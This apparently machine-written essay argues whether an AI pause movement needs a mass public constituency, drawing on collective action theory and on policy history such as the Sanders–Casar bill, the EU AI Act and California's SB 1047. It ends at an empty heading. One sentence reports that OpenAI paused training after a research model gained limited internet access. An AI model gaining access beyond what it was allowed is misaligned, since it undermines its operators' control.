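# Why an AI pause movement might need a mass public constituency

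## The proposed pause and two strategies for winning it

An AI pause would halt development of the most capable AI systems, known as frontier AI, until stated safety conditions are met. Only a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build these systems. Supporters of a pause worry that one of these companies will build superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly every mental task, before anyone knows how to control it.

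Supporters agree much more about the goal than about the method. Some follow an insider strategy of briefing officials, giving expert advice and drafting laws. Others think such persuasion can only achieve so much, because even a fully convinced politician still has to deal with a rich industry, a government that wants to win an international race, and voters who have never raised the subject. They argue for an outsider strategy of protest, mass contact with legislators and elections. This strategy aims to build a constituency, a group of people who share a demand, are organised enough for politicians to see and count them, and may vote on it.

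### What counts as a pause

PauseAI's *Theory of Change* calls for a worldwide halt to frontier AI development until people know how to do it "safely and under democratic control". Politicians and companies use the word "pause" for much weaker arrangements. A company's voluntary halt, a national law and an international treaty differ in whom they bind and in who can end them.

Several companies have promised to stop development under certain conditions. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, collects some of these pledges. Meta said it would "stop development", and OpenAI that it would "halt further development", if their systems advanced beyond their ability to operate them safely and safeguards were missing. Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026),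 the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI chose the dates and scope itself, and the pause did not bind its rivals.

A national law binds every developer in the country, and courts can punish violations. In the United States, a bill usually starts in a committee of the House or the Senate, and both chambers must pass the same text before it goes to the president. Two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto. For most bills the harder obstacle is in the Senate, where 60 of the 100 senators must vote to end debate before a simple majority can pass the bill. So 41 senators can stop a bill that a majority supports. Some budget measures are exempt from this rule, but a ban on developing a technology would not be. In practice, a pause law would need votes from both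 parties unless one of them held 60 seats.

A treaty binds only the governments that join it. Once negotiators agree on a text, governments sign it, but a signature usually shows only an intention to join. A state takes on the obligations when it ratifies, and the treaty takes effect once enough states have ratified. In the United States, ratification needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 attend. Congress would probably also have to pass a law to apply the treaty's terms to private companies.

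PauseAI wants a treaty because it expects companies and countries to keep racing if only some of them stop. It cites as precedents the treaties against blinding laser weapons and against CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. It also describes a route that needs no treaty. Nvidia designs nearly all the chips for training AI, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. PauseAI reasons that if any of the three stopped, the whole industry would stop. This seems too strong, because Google trains its models on chips of its own design, and the chips already in data centres would keep running if new production halted. A halt would still slow the industry badly, and it would take one or two governments instead of dozens.

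### The letter of 2023 and the campaign groups

The public campaign began in March 2023 with an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 that works on large-scale risks from technology. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories would not, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. No major laboratory stopped, and no government forced one to. In the week after the letter, however, YouGov found 58 to 61 per cent of American adults in favour of a pause on AI research, depending on the wording, and the research group Rethink Priorities found 51 per cent when it repeated the poll. The argument for a mass constituency tries to explain roughly this situation, in which polls show majority support for a pause but no law requires one.

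PauseAI, which started in 2023, is the group most committed to this argument. Da Rui and Fournes make the argument most fully in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a 2026 post addressed to people who already work on AI risk. They report organised groups in more than 15 countries, thousands of supporters and volunteers, and total spending of about $600,000 since PauseAI started. They also describe a London protest of 300 people as the largest AI safety protest at the time. That is small by the standards of almost any other movement, so the mass constituency is still mostly a plan.

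PauseAI US, founded by Holly Elmore, who came to the subject from animal advocacy, is a separate organisation with its own leadership and approach. ControlAI, a nonprofit that began in Britain, briefs legislators on the danger of superintelligence and presses them to ban the technology. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in California, spent about two decades on the technical problem of controlling advanced AI and now argues mainly for an international halt. Da Rui and Fournes class ControlAI and MIRI as policy organisations, meaning groups that develop proposals for governing frontier AI and take them to politicians.

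### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Congress now has a bill that contains a pause. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence.

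The bill contains a permanent ban and a temporary pause, which have different triggers. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the permanent ban covers any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors' earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), set the bar lower, at systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The change matters because an existing model might already meet the lower bar. OpenAI released its model Astra on the day of the announcement, and Axios quoted the company's president, Greg Brockman, as saying it might already qualify as artificial general intelligence, the usual name for AI at about the human level.

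The temporary pause covers systems whose training took 10^25 or more arithmetic operations. Epoch AI, a research group, puts GPT-4 at about twice that figure, so the threshold would cover every frontier model since 2023. The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, Stan writes, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Developers would also have to submit plans before they began and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). PauseAI asks for a different end condition. Under this one, development could resume while researchers still had no reliable way to control the systems, although the ban on superintelligence itself would remain.

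The bill would also ban systems on the way to superintelligence. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that showed any of six "precursor" traits, which include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and automating or greatly speeding up AI research. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. For companies, the sponsors propose a "corporate death penalty", which normally means forced dissolution. The new department would also have to work with the State Department towards international agreements to ban superintelligence.

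Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a hostile piece in a libertarian magazine, argues persuasively that the bill's list of precursor traits would outlaw AI that leading laboratories have already built. The sponsors wrote in their own press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", which is one of the listed traits. If this reading is right, the temporary pause matters less than it seems, because the laboratories would have to remove the forbidden abilities from their current models even after the pause ended. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI. That may be true of most AI products, but the bill could still restrict the most advanced models heavily.

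Reactions to the bill only partly followed the divide between the AI industry and its critics. Current employees of AI companies endorsed it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a technology policy think tank, called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake" that would deprive Americans of medical progress and lower prices.

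The Act has little chance of passing as it stands. The Associated Press gave it long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress, and in the week of its introduction President Trump told the United Nations that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI. If Congress does not pass the Act, numbered S. 5493 in the Senate, by 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to start again. In an interview released on 11 November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" for the new Congress, aimed only at recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI in repeated rounds. Reason reports that he thought it might even attract Republicans. It would almost certainly need their votes to pass under the Senate's 60-vote rule.

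### Inside and outside work

In 2023, Elmore described the choice of strategy in its usual terms, as one between an inside game and an outside game. People who play the inside game work within the system they want to change, by taking jobs at AI companies, advising governments, or writing proposals for officials. People who play the outside game pressure the system from outside, through protests, open letters, and calls and letters to politicians. She thought AI safety had used only half of the available methods because, before ChatGPT, most people took the risk for science fiction. A public campaign would have had no audience, so only quiet work could get anywhere. By 2023 a public campaign could find an audience, but people in AI safety still favored quiet work out of habit.

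Elmore's model was animal advocacy. The Humane League wins welfare promises from food companies and also holds protests, while more radical activists break into farms at night to film the animals. She argued that a company is more willing to make a promise when the alternative is worse for it. She expected outside pressure to help insiders in the same way, by giving AI companies and legislators a reason to talk to them. She also thought it risky to rely on insiders alone, because people who are paid by an industry, or need access to it, may come to share its view of what is reasonable. Insiders had told her that clumsy newcomers would spoil relationships in Washington. She agreed that they might, but worried more that one party would adopt the cause and the other would then reject it.

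The distinction applies better to methods than to organisations, since PauseAI both runs protests and sends volunteers to meet politicians. Da Rui and Fournes prefer four roles described by the social movement strategist Bill Moyer: citizens who accept the cause as legitimate, reformers who work inside institutions, rebels who force the issue from the margins, and change agents who organise the citizens. They put PauseAI among the change agents, and say that it uses protests to show how many people care and how serious they are. They therefore propose using both strategies at once, with the outside strategy pursued on a much larger scale than it is now.

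### The argument for a constituency

Without the details of any one campaign, the argument runs as follows.

1. Many people are concerned about advanced AI, but few of them are organised.
2. The companies and governments that want development to continue are organised.
3. Elected politicians respond to organised pressure more than to private conviction or to polls.
4. So a binding pause, one that law or treaty enforces, needs an organised constituency behind it.

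The first premise rests partly on free-riding, people's tendency to leave the work to others when they will share the result anyway. The second is complicated by the fact that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have called for more government oversight than Trump wants, according to the Associated Press. But asking for more oversight is far from accepting a halt, and the industry could still fight one.

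PauseAI's own writings differ over the third premise. Its *Theory of Change* says that its lobbying mainly addresses politicians' lack of information and "emotional internalization", although it adds that even well-informed politicians might not want to slow down. Da Rui and Fournes emphasize incentives. They say the briefings are already good, but politicians who agree and then do nothing face no consequences. If politicians mostly lack information, a few skilled briefers might be enough, and money for a mass movement would do more good elsewhere. If they lack incentives, more briefings will only produce more politicians who privately agree. The evidence in the post is thin. It reports that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, told a PauseAI conference in Brussels that she agreed but needed more public support.

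Even if all three premises are true, they show only that a constituency would help. To conclude that a pause *needs* one, its defenders also have to show that nothing else could do the same work. A disaster might frighten governments into acting, or a president might halt development on grounds of national security, with no movement behind either decision. Da Rui and Fournes meet part of this objection by giving the movement a more limited place. They list five conditions for an international pause:

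1. a public mandate visible enough that leaders gain by signing;
2. enough agreement among elites that pausing is the responsible position;
3. enough political will in several major powers that refusing to cooperate becomes unattractive;
4. a technical and legal framework that is ready to use;
5. the capacity to turn a triggering event into political action.

They say that a movement like PauseAI can supply the public mandate, the political will in major powers and the capacity to act on an event. They leave elite agreement and the framework mostly to experts and policy organisations. On this view, a disaster is the most likely occasion for a pause, and a movement has to exist beforehand to make use of it, so the two are not rivals. This is plausible, but it implies that mass support alone will not bring about a pause.

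The claim about major powers is the most ambitious of the three, and the authors soften it a few paragraphs later, writing that PauseAI's work "primarily enables" these conditions. The post is a fundraising appeal as well as an analysis, with funds due to run out in October 2026. Volunteers can plausibly build a public mandate in a democracy, but they are less likely to create political will in Beijing, and a treaty without China would leave in place much of the race that PauseAI wants to end.

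## Why a large public is harder to organise than a small industry

Many people worry about advanced AI, but few of them are organised. The economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) gives a reason to expect this to last, even as the subject becomes familiar and the campaign groups mature. It argues that a large group of people who want the same thing will usually fail to work for it, even if they agree on the goal and how to reach it, while a small group with no more at stake in total may succeed. If Olson was right, AI companies have an advantage over the public that would last even if the public won every debate.

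### Olson's argument

A public good, such as national defence, is a benefit that nobody can feasibly withhold from some members of a group once others have it. Olson pointed out that every shared political goal has this property. A tariff lets every firm in an industry charge higher prices, including firms that gave nothing to the lobbying campaign. A pause would protect even people who had never heard of it. Defeating a pause is also a public good for the AI companies, because a public good only has to benefit the group that wants it and may harm everyone else.

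The members of a large group with a shared interest all want the benefit, but each would prefer that others contribute. A person in a group of millions can see that the result will be almost the same whatever she does, and that she will enjoy it either way. In purely material terms, she does best by free-riding. Olson argued that this holds even though the group would get nothing if everyone reasoned the same way, because her choice does not affect theirs. If one member of a large organisation stops paying dues, nobody else notices, so nobody else leaves because of it.

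He tested whether loyalty could overcome this by looking at the modern state, which can call on patriotism, ideology and a common culture, and which provides the law and order that everyone needs. No major state in modern history has managed to support itself through voluntary contributions. I think the comparison with taxation proves less than he wanted, because a state needs a large share of the national income, while a campaign needs modest sums from a minority. A million active supporters would make an enormous movement, and they would be fewer than one in 200 American adults.

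Small groups are different because one member's share of the benefit may be large enough to justify paying the whole cost. If *F* is a member's share of the group's gain, *V* the total gain and *C* the cost, Olson's condition for acting alone is *F* × *V* > *C*. Lobbying only changes the chance of winning, so for political campaigns the condition becomes:

personal benefit × change in the odds of success > personal cost

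As an invented example, suppose that five AI companies would each lose $2 billion from a safety rule, and that $50 million of lobbying would change the rule's chance of passing by 5 percentage points. Suppose also that 100 million citizens each value the rule at $100, so both sides have $10 billion at stake. If we assume that a citizen's dollar has the same effect as a company's, a $50 donation changes the rule's chance of passing by 0.000005 percentage points.

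| Who pays | Personal stake | Payment | Expected personal gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company | $2 billion | $50 million | $100 million |
| A citizen | $100 | $50 | $0.000005 |
| A citizen whose life is at stake | $100,000 | $50 | $0.005 |

The company doubles its money even if its four rivals pay nothing. The first citizen gives $50 and gets back a tiny fraction of a cent. The second values the rule a thousand times as much and still gets back only half a cent. A citizen acting only from self-interest would have to value the rule at $1 billion to justify giving $50.

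Yet in the first case the public as a whole would get the same return as the industry, an expected $10 for every dollar spent. If all 100 million citizens gave 50 cents, they would match the company's $50 million, and each could expect to gain $5. They don't, because each citizen receives only a hundred-millionth of what their own money buys. This is discouraging for a campaign against AI risk, because convincing people of the danger, even to their own lives, gives them almost no selfish reason to help.

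The companies also have some incentive to free-ride. If one pays for lobbying, its four rivals gain $100 million each for nothing, so each would rather wait for another to act. Olson expected small groups to spend less than would be best for them together, and the largest member to pay more than its share, which he called the "exploitation" of the great by the small. American business groups fit this description. *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America* (Walker, 1983) reports that about 5 per cent of the members of the National Association of Manufacturers supplied roughly half of its funds in the 1940s. But even an industry that lobbies less than would be best for it may lobby far more than the public does.

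Olson says large groups can solve the problem either by compelling people to contribute, as a state does through taxes, or by offering a selective incentive, a benefit that only contributors receive. The political power of a large organisation is then a by-product of something else it does. AARP, the American association for older people, is the classic example. Walker reports that it and its sister group of retired teachers grew from about 750,000 members in 1965 to 13 million in 1979, mainly because members could get medical insurance, discounts and group holidays. The joint organisation then spoke for all these members in debates about pensions and health care, whatever their reasons for joining.

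A campaign for a pause has nothing as useful as insurance to sell its supporters. It can offer friendship and training, which matter to active volunteers but probably not to millions of occasional supporters. An alliance with trade unions or churches may be more practical, because they have already organised their own members.

### A pause in Wilson's grid

Olson's theory concerns the two sides' ability to organise. The political scientist James Q. Wilson used a similar contrast to sort policies by the kind of politics they produce. *Models of Regulation* (DeLong, 1982), a review of Wilson's work, describes his grid, in which a policy's costs and benefits may each fall on many people or on a few. The examples below are only illustrations.

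| | Costs fall on many | Costs fall on a few |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits go to many** | Majoritarian politics: a national pension | Entrepreneurial politics: a limit on factory pollution |
| **Benefits go to a few** | Client politics: a subsidy for one crop | Interest-group politics: a dispute between a union and employers |

A pause is most like the pollution limit. A few companies and their investors would bear large, immediate costs, while everyone would benefit from a lower risk of catastrophe. It is an extreme case because many of the people who would benefit live abroad or are not yet born, and so cannot vote in the countries that have to act. Wilson called this kind of politics entrepreneurial because somebody has to take up the cause of an unorganised public and get its attention. The usual example is Ralph Nader's campaign for safer cars, which helped bring about a federal law in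 1966.

Wilson was more hopeful about such causes than Olson's argument would suggest. Contemporary Thinkers' *An Introduction to the Work of James Q. Wilson* presents the grid as a corrective to the cynical view that special interests always win, and describes entrepreneurial politics as "an unexpectedly powerful force" in the United States between 1966 and 1994. The grid helps explain the obstacles a campaign faces, but it is not a sound basis for forecasting the result.

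Its categories also depend on perceived costs and benefits, which both sides can try to change. When ITIF, the technology think tank, argues that a ban would deprive Americans of medical progress and lower prices, it is in effect presenting the policy as majoritarian, with ordinary people bearing costs too. Campaigners can instead appeal to workers who expect AI to take their jobs. Those workers have more to gain individually and may already belong to a union, so the contest would look more like interest-group politics. But they want their jobs protected, which a pause on frontier systems might not do.

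DeLong also reports an objection from the legal scholar Peter Schuck, who asked what happens when nobody knows how the costs and benefits will fall. Advanced AI is close to a pure case of this. Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone and someone who expects it to cure cancer will classify the costs and benefits of a pause differently, and no existing evidence can settle their disagreement. The companies face less uncertainty because they know that a halt would cost them money next year, whatever superintelligence would eventually do.

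### An industry that gains power as it grows

The industry's political advantage over the public may grow with time. In *Regulating AI*, Callander (2025) describes regulation of a new technology as a race. Policymakers learn about most harms only after people start using the technology, but that use also makes the industry larger and therefore more politically powerful. By the time officials know which rules they want, they may no longer be able to pass them. He cites the cryptocurrency industry, which used the high market value of its largest firms to make the biggest political contributions of the 2024 American elections.

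Callander also explains why popularity is not enough. Politicians want votes, but they can safely ignore voters who have not heard of an issue, or who have an opinion about it but will vote on other grounds. An organised group can deliver votes, and he lists four things that determine how many: its numbers, the public's sympathy for its message, its money, and whether its supporters live where they can affect an election. AI companies are strongest in money. A mass movement could plausibly do better on numbers and location, which an industry with few employees cannot easily buy.

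Callander's own remedies, however, do not rely on a mass movement. One is to hand authority over AI to an independent agency before the industry becomes too strong. The Senate's 60-vote rule would then help to protect the agency, just as it would make a pause law hard to repeal. He also suggests separating the richest parts of the industry from those with many jobs and a popular message, so that no single bloc has every source of power. These are sensible ideas for insiders to pursue, but Congress would still have to pass them against the wishes of the companies they are meant to restrain.

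### Entrepreneurs and patrons

Olson's theory, taken literally, predicts far fewer public causes than exist. Environmental and consumer groups can't compel anyone to join, and the clean air or safer products they want would benefit members and non-members alike. Walker tried to find out how they survive. In 1980 and 1981 he surveyed American associations concerned with national policy and got usable answers from 564. About a fifth were citizen groups, open to people of any occupation. Half of these had started since 1960, and over those two decades they had multiplied about twice as fast as groups based on an occupation. The survey overstates this growth, as Walker acknowledged, because it missed groups that had already disbanded and citizen groups probably disband sooner, but many citizen groups clearly existed.

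Selective incentives did not explain it. Only about 15 per cent of the citizen groups offered insurance, and on average they earned about 1 per cent of their revenue from insurance commissions and personal services. Walker's explanation was patrons, meaning rich individuals, foundations, government agencies and other organisations that gave money from outside the membership. About 89 per cent of the citizen groups had needed such help to get started, compared with 34 per cent of the groups from profit-making industries. Even once established, the citizen groups got only 36 per cent of their revenue from dues and 43 per cent from patrons.

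Patrons fit Olson's theory better than they first appear to. A donor who gives a million dollars may care so much about the outcome, or value the influence and recognition so highly, that giving is worthwhile even if nobody else does. The same reasoning can explain political entrepreneurs. A founder who builds a campaign group gets a salary, a career and some standing, and a senator who takes up a neglected cause may get votes and attention. None of them needs millions of people to contribute first. They can also make it easier for supporters to help by telling them which bill matters and whom to call, so that helping takes two minutes instead of a week of research.

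An AI movement should expect to depend on large donors at the beginning. In Walker's survey, private individuals were the patrons most willing to take a risk on new groups. Among groups with support from individuals, 42 per cent had started with individuals as their only backers. The equivalent figures were 16 per cent for foundations and 13 per cent for government agencies. The survey predates the internet, and start-up money may matter less now that reaching sympathetic strangers costs very little, but groups still have to pay staff.

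Relying on one main funder is dangerous. Students for a Democratic Society, the American student group of the 1960s, had more than 20,000 paying members in 1966 but got most of its income from the United Auto Workers. When the group became too radical for the union, the union stopped its grants, and the group's central organisation collapsed almost at once. The National Student Association nearly collapsed in 1967 for a different reason: the public learned that the Central Intelligence Agency had funded it for years. An AI campaign whose main donor had made a fortune from AI companies could face either problem.

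A more basic problem with the reply that patrons can fund public causes is that Walker counted organisations, not constituencies. A donor can pay for an office in Washington, a staff of experts and a mailing list without creating one voter who will punish a legislator over AI. That funding would get public causes heard, but this is at least as good an argument for funding insiders as for funding a mass movement. To support a mass movement, patrons have to pay for local organising that would continue, at least in part, without them.

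His survey also found that more than half of the 46 groups for the elderly had started after 1965, the year Congress created Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people. Groups in education, transport and environmental protection also often followed the major laws in their fields. If AI policy develops in this way, a modest first law may do more to build a constituency than a constituency does to get that law passed. A new agency would give people something to defend, and perhaps a source of grants. This does not show that a pause could come before a constituency. Medicare gave millions of identifiable people a benefit they could see, whereas people could not see the catastrophe that a successful pause had prevented.

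### Moral motives

Olson's argument assumes that citizens care only about themselves, but most people who join a campaign against extinction do not think about what they will personally get in return. Olson accepted that a group of altruists might act together, but thought this was "usually of no practical importance". However, he was writing mainly about economic interests, and conceded that his theory was "not particularly useful" for studying religious and philanthropic groups. A pause movement resembles these groups at least as much as it resembles a producers' lobby.

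Giving makes more financial sense for a citizen who counts other people's gains as well as her own. In the invented example, her $50 bought her only $0.000005, but it bought all 100 million citizens together $500. If she cared about each stranger as much as herself, the gift would be well worth making. She would break even if she gave a stranger's gain only a tenth of the weight of her own. If everyone's stake were $100,000, the gift would be worth $500,000 to the whole group, and a weight of one ten-thousandth would be enough. High stakes therefore help a great deal in recruiting people who are even slightly altruistic, but very little in recruiting selfish people. On this reasoning, campaigners who talk about protecting children or future generations have a better argument than those who tell listeners to save themselves.

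A single $50 gift makes no noticeable difference, but a very small chance of affecting a very large number of people can still justify giving it. It is less safe to assume that each dollar has the same effect. Fifty dollars given to a badly run campaign may change nothing, and a generous person has many other causes to choose from. Moral motives therefore make mass participation possible without making it likely, and they give people a reason to ask whether a campaign is effective.

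Other people act from duty, or because staying silent would feel dishonest, and the odds of success hardly matter to them. This makes them valuable in a movement's early years, when the odds are poor, but they may be few, and they get tired. Walker took it as established that groups for disadvantaged people are typically short-lived if they rely only on their members' money and devotion to the cause.

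### Thresholds and hidden opinions

Olson's example of the dues-payer assumes that joining costs the same however many others join. But for many political acts, the risk to each person depends on how many others take part. The first person to strike may lose her job, while the thousandth is fairly safe. The sociologist Mark Granovetter built a theory on this difference in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before she will, the point at which the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks for her.

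Mark Granovetter's "Threshold Models of Collective Behavior" describes 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before they join, and the thresholds run from 0 to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with a threshold of 1, and the two of them bring in a third, until all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 is replaced by someone with a threshold of 2, nobody follows the first person, and an almost identical crowd produces one rioter instead of 100.

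The average opinion in a group is a poor guide to what the group will do. Granovetter suggested that his models might be especially useful where most people favour an action but nobody takes it, and polls suggest that an AI pause is in a similar position. Another explanation for the inaction is that people may support a pause when a pollster asks but not care much about it. The two explanations call for different campaigns, and a poll that measures only support can't distinguish between them.

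Chance plays a large part in this theory. If crowds of 100 gather at random from a city with evenly spread thresholds, about half of them will produce no rioters or only one, because they lack someone who would start a riot or someone who would join the first rioter. A movement can therefore learn little from one failed event, and it has reason to make many small attempts. If each attempt independently has a 10 per cent chance of catching on, the chance that at least one of ten will do so is about 65 per cent.

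Free-riding and threshold effects work against each other as a movement grows. Each new member is less necessary, which is a reason not to join, but joining also becomes safer and more normal. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the act. A donation of $50 costs $50 however many others give, so threshold effects help little with fundraising. An engineer who publicly criticises her employer, or a legislator who breaks with party leaders, takes a risk that falls quickly once others have done the same. Threshold effects matter most for people like these, who are far fewer than the general public.

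The economist Timur Kuran, in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), added that people may hide what they want. In his model a person knows that her own influence on the outcome is negligible, as in Olson's, so she ignores it when choosing which side to support publicly. She weighs her reputation, which depends on how many others publicly take each side, against the discomfort of pretending to hold a view she does not. When the opposition looks weak, many of its sympathisers publicly support the government. A small event that makes the opposition look stronger can lead a few of them to support it openly, which makes it look stronger still. Kuran used this to explain why revolutions surprise people. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran fell, a CIA study described his position as very secure. In the spring of 1978 even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately expected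 the Shah to stay in power.

Ordinary citizens do not seem to be hiding their views on AI, since majorities tell pollsters they favour a pause. Politicians and company employees have more to lose by speaking openly. On Kuran's account, visible public support could lead politicians who privately agree with PauseAI to say so, because it would make their opinion respectable, even if they did not fear losing the next election. However, it would be unwise to plan around a sudden cascade of people revealing their views, because while those views are hidden, observers cannot easily tell a movement close to success from one with few sympathisers. A London protest of 300 people is compatible with both.

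## What work with policymakers has won and lost in AI law

Most of the AI safety policy that governments adopted between 2023 and 2025 came from people who worked with officials, companies and legislators, and protesters had little to do with it. Anyone who thinks a pause needs a mass constituency has to explain why the same method would fail to win a pause.

### Promises, institutes and an executive order

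In November 2023 the British government held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in signing a declaration that advanced AI could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. That was quick progress for a subject most politicians had barely heard of a year earlier, but the declaration imposed no duties on the signatories. At the Paris summit of February 2025, where investment had become a main theme, Britain and the United States did not sign the closing statement.

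A more lasting result was Britain's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests new models for dangerous abilities. It hired leading technical staff from the AI laboratories, and other countries set up similar institutes, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*. Ministers gave it no legal power to demand access to a model or stop a release, so it relied on the companies' cooperation. It survived Labour's election victory in 2024, but the new government renamed it the AI Security Institute and shifted its focus towards crime and national security. The Trump administration also removed the word "safety" from the American institute's name.

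In July 2023, seven AI companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. That is a conditional pause on paper, but each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them, and nobody can take it to court for getting this wrong. Carnegie Endowment's *All Eyes on Sacramento* (2024) pointed out that many companies had agreed to test their models, but no law required them to.

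President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to require developers to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of their safety tests. It gave officials information but no power to stop anything. Insiders could get the order within a year of ChatGPT's release because it needed no vote in Congress. For the same reason, Trump could cancel it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Few voters had heard of the reporting rule, so cancelling it probably lost him no support.

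### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 is the strongest law that insiders have helped to win. Transformer reports that safety advocates inside regulatory bodies championed its rules on transparency and on red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations must assess and reduce the most serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine them up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover and tell them to withdraw a model from the European market. This withdrawal power is closer to a power to halt a model than anything in American law, but it would not prevent a company from training the same model in Texas.

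The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models were nearly dropped before the Act passed. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing them with codes of conduct, partly to protect young European developers such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The rules survived, but two years later the European Commission proposed weakening and delaying parts of the Act in its Digital Omnibus. The longest proposed delays were for AI used in sensitive decisions such as hiring and lending, while the duties on frontier developers stayed mostly in place.

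Companies had many chances to shape that package. According to LobbyControl's *The EU’s 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), the Commission held five workshops while drafting it, and the 138 attendees included 114 companies and only nine civil society organisations. *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026), by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, matches the proposed changes to earlier industry demands. A match does not prove that lobbying caused the change, because some officials may have needed little persuading. Mario Draghi, an adviser to the Commission, had already named the Act as a target for deregulation in September 2024.

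### The veto of SB 1047

The clearest test of the insider strategy was California's SB 1047, a bill on AI models that cost more than $100 million to train, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. Brice (2024), in *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, explains that the bill would have required developers to run safety tests and, with no federal law in place, would have set a national standard in practice. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would also have had to be able to switch off any model under their control and to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. KQED, a public broadcaster, reports that supporters saw the bill as turning the companies' voluntary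 commitments into law.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, endorsed the bill, and more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies asked Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it. But Fei-Fei Li, a prominent Stanford researcher, argued against it in the press. An opinion piece in The Guardian complained that she had not disclosed running a billion-dollar AI start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that was fighting the bill.

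The industry was also divided. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Anthropic supported the bill only after Wiener accepted several of its amendments, including one that restricted the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred.

Each side had its own polls. The American Prospect reports that the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, one of the bill's sponsors, found 77 per cent support across the state. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, published a poll worded so hostilely that another sponsor called it "questionable at best and devious at worst", but even that poll found no majority against the bill. According to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, which takes the supporters' view, people from both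 sides then agreed on a fair wording, and a poll using it still found that Californians favoured the bill.

Opponents concentrated on a much smaller audience. Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, a confidant of Governor Newsom, as a lobbyist. Ron Conway, a large Democratic donor with stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly also lobbied hard. Both details come from Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, which is hostile to the governor. On 15 August, eight California Democrats in Congress asked Newsom to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, came out against it the next day.

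The legislature passed SB 1047 anyway, by 48 votes to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he noted early on that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in the state. His main objection was that the bill could create a "false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (TheZvi) found this hard to believe, since Newsom would have been even more likely to veto a bill that covered more models. He thought Newsom was worried about innovation, had given in to lobbying, or was thinking of a run for president.

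Newsom's veto is good evidence that popularity in polls is not enough. Term limits prevented him from running for governor again, so Californians who liked the bill had no direct way to punish him. Donors and members of Congress could still affect his chances if he ran for president. A constituency in California alone might not have changed his mind, but one spread across the early presidential primary states might have done more. Still, experts and a few small advocacy groups had won majorities in both chambers without a mass movement, so an insider could reasonably conclude that their strategy nearly worked and was worth trying again.

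### What passed after the veto

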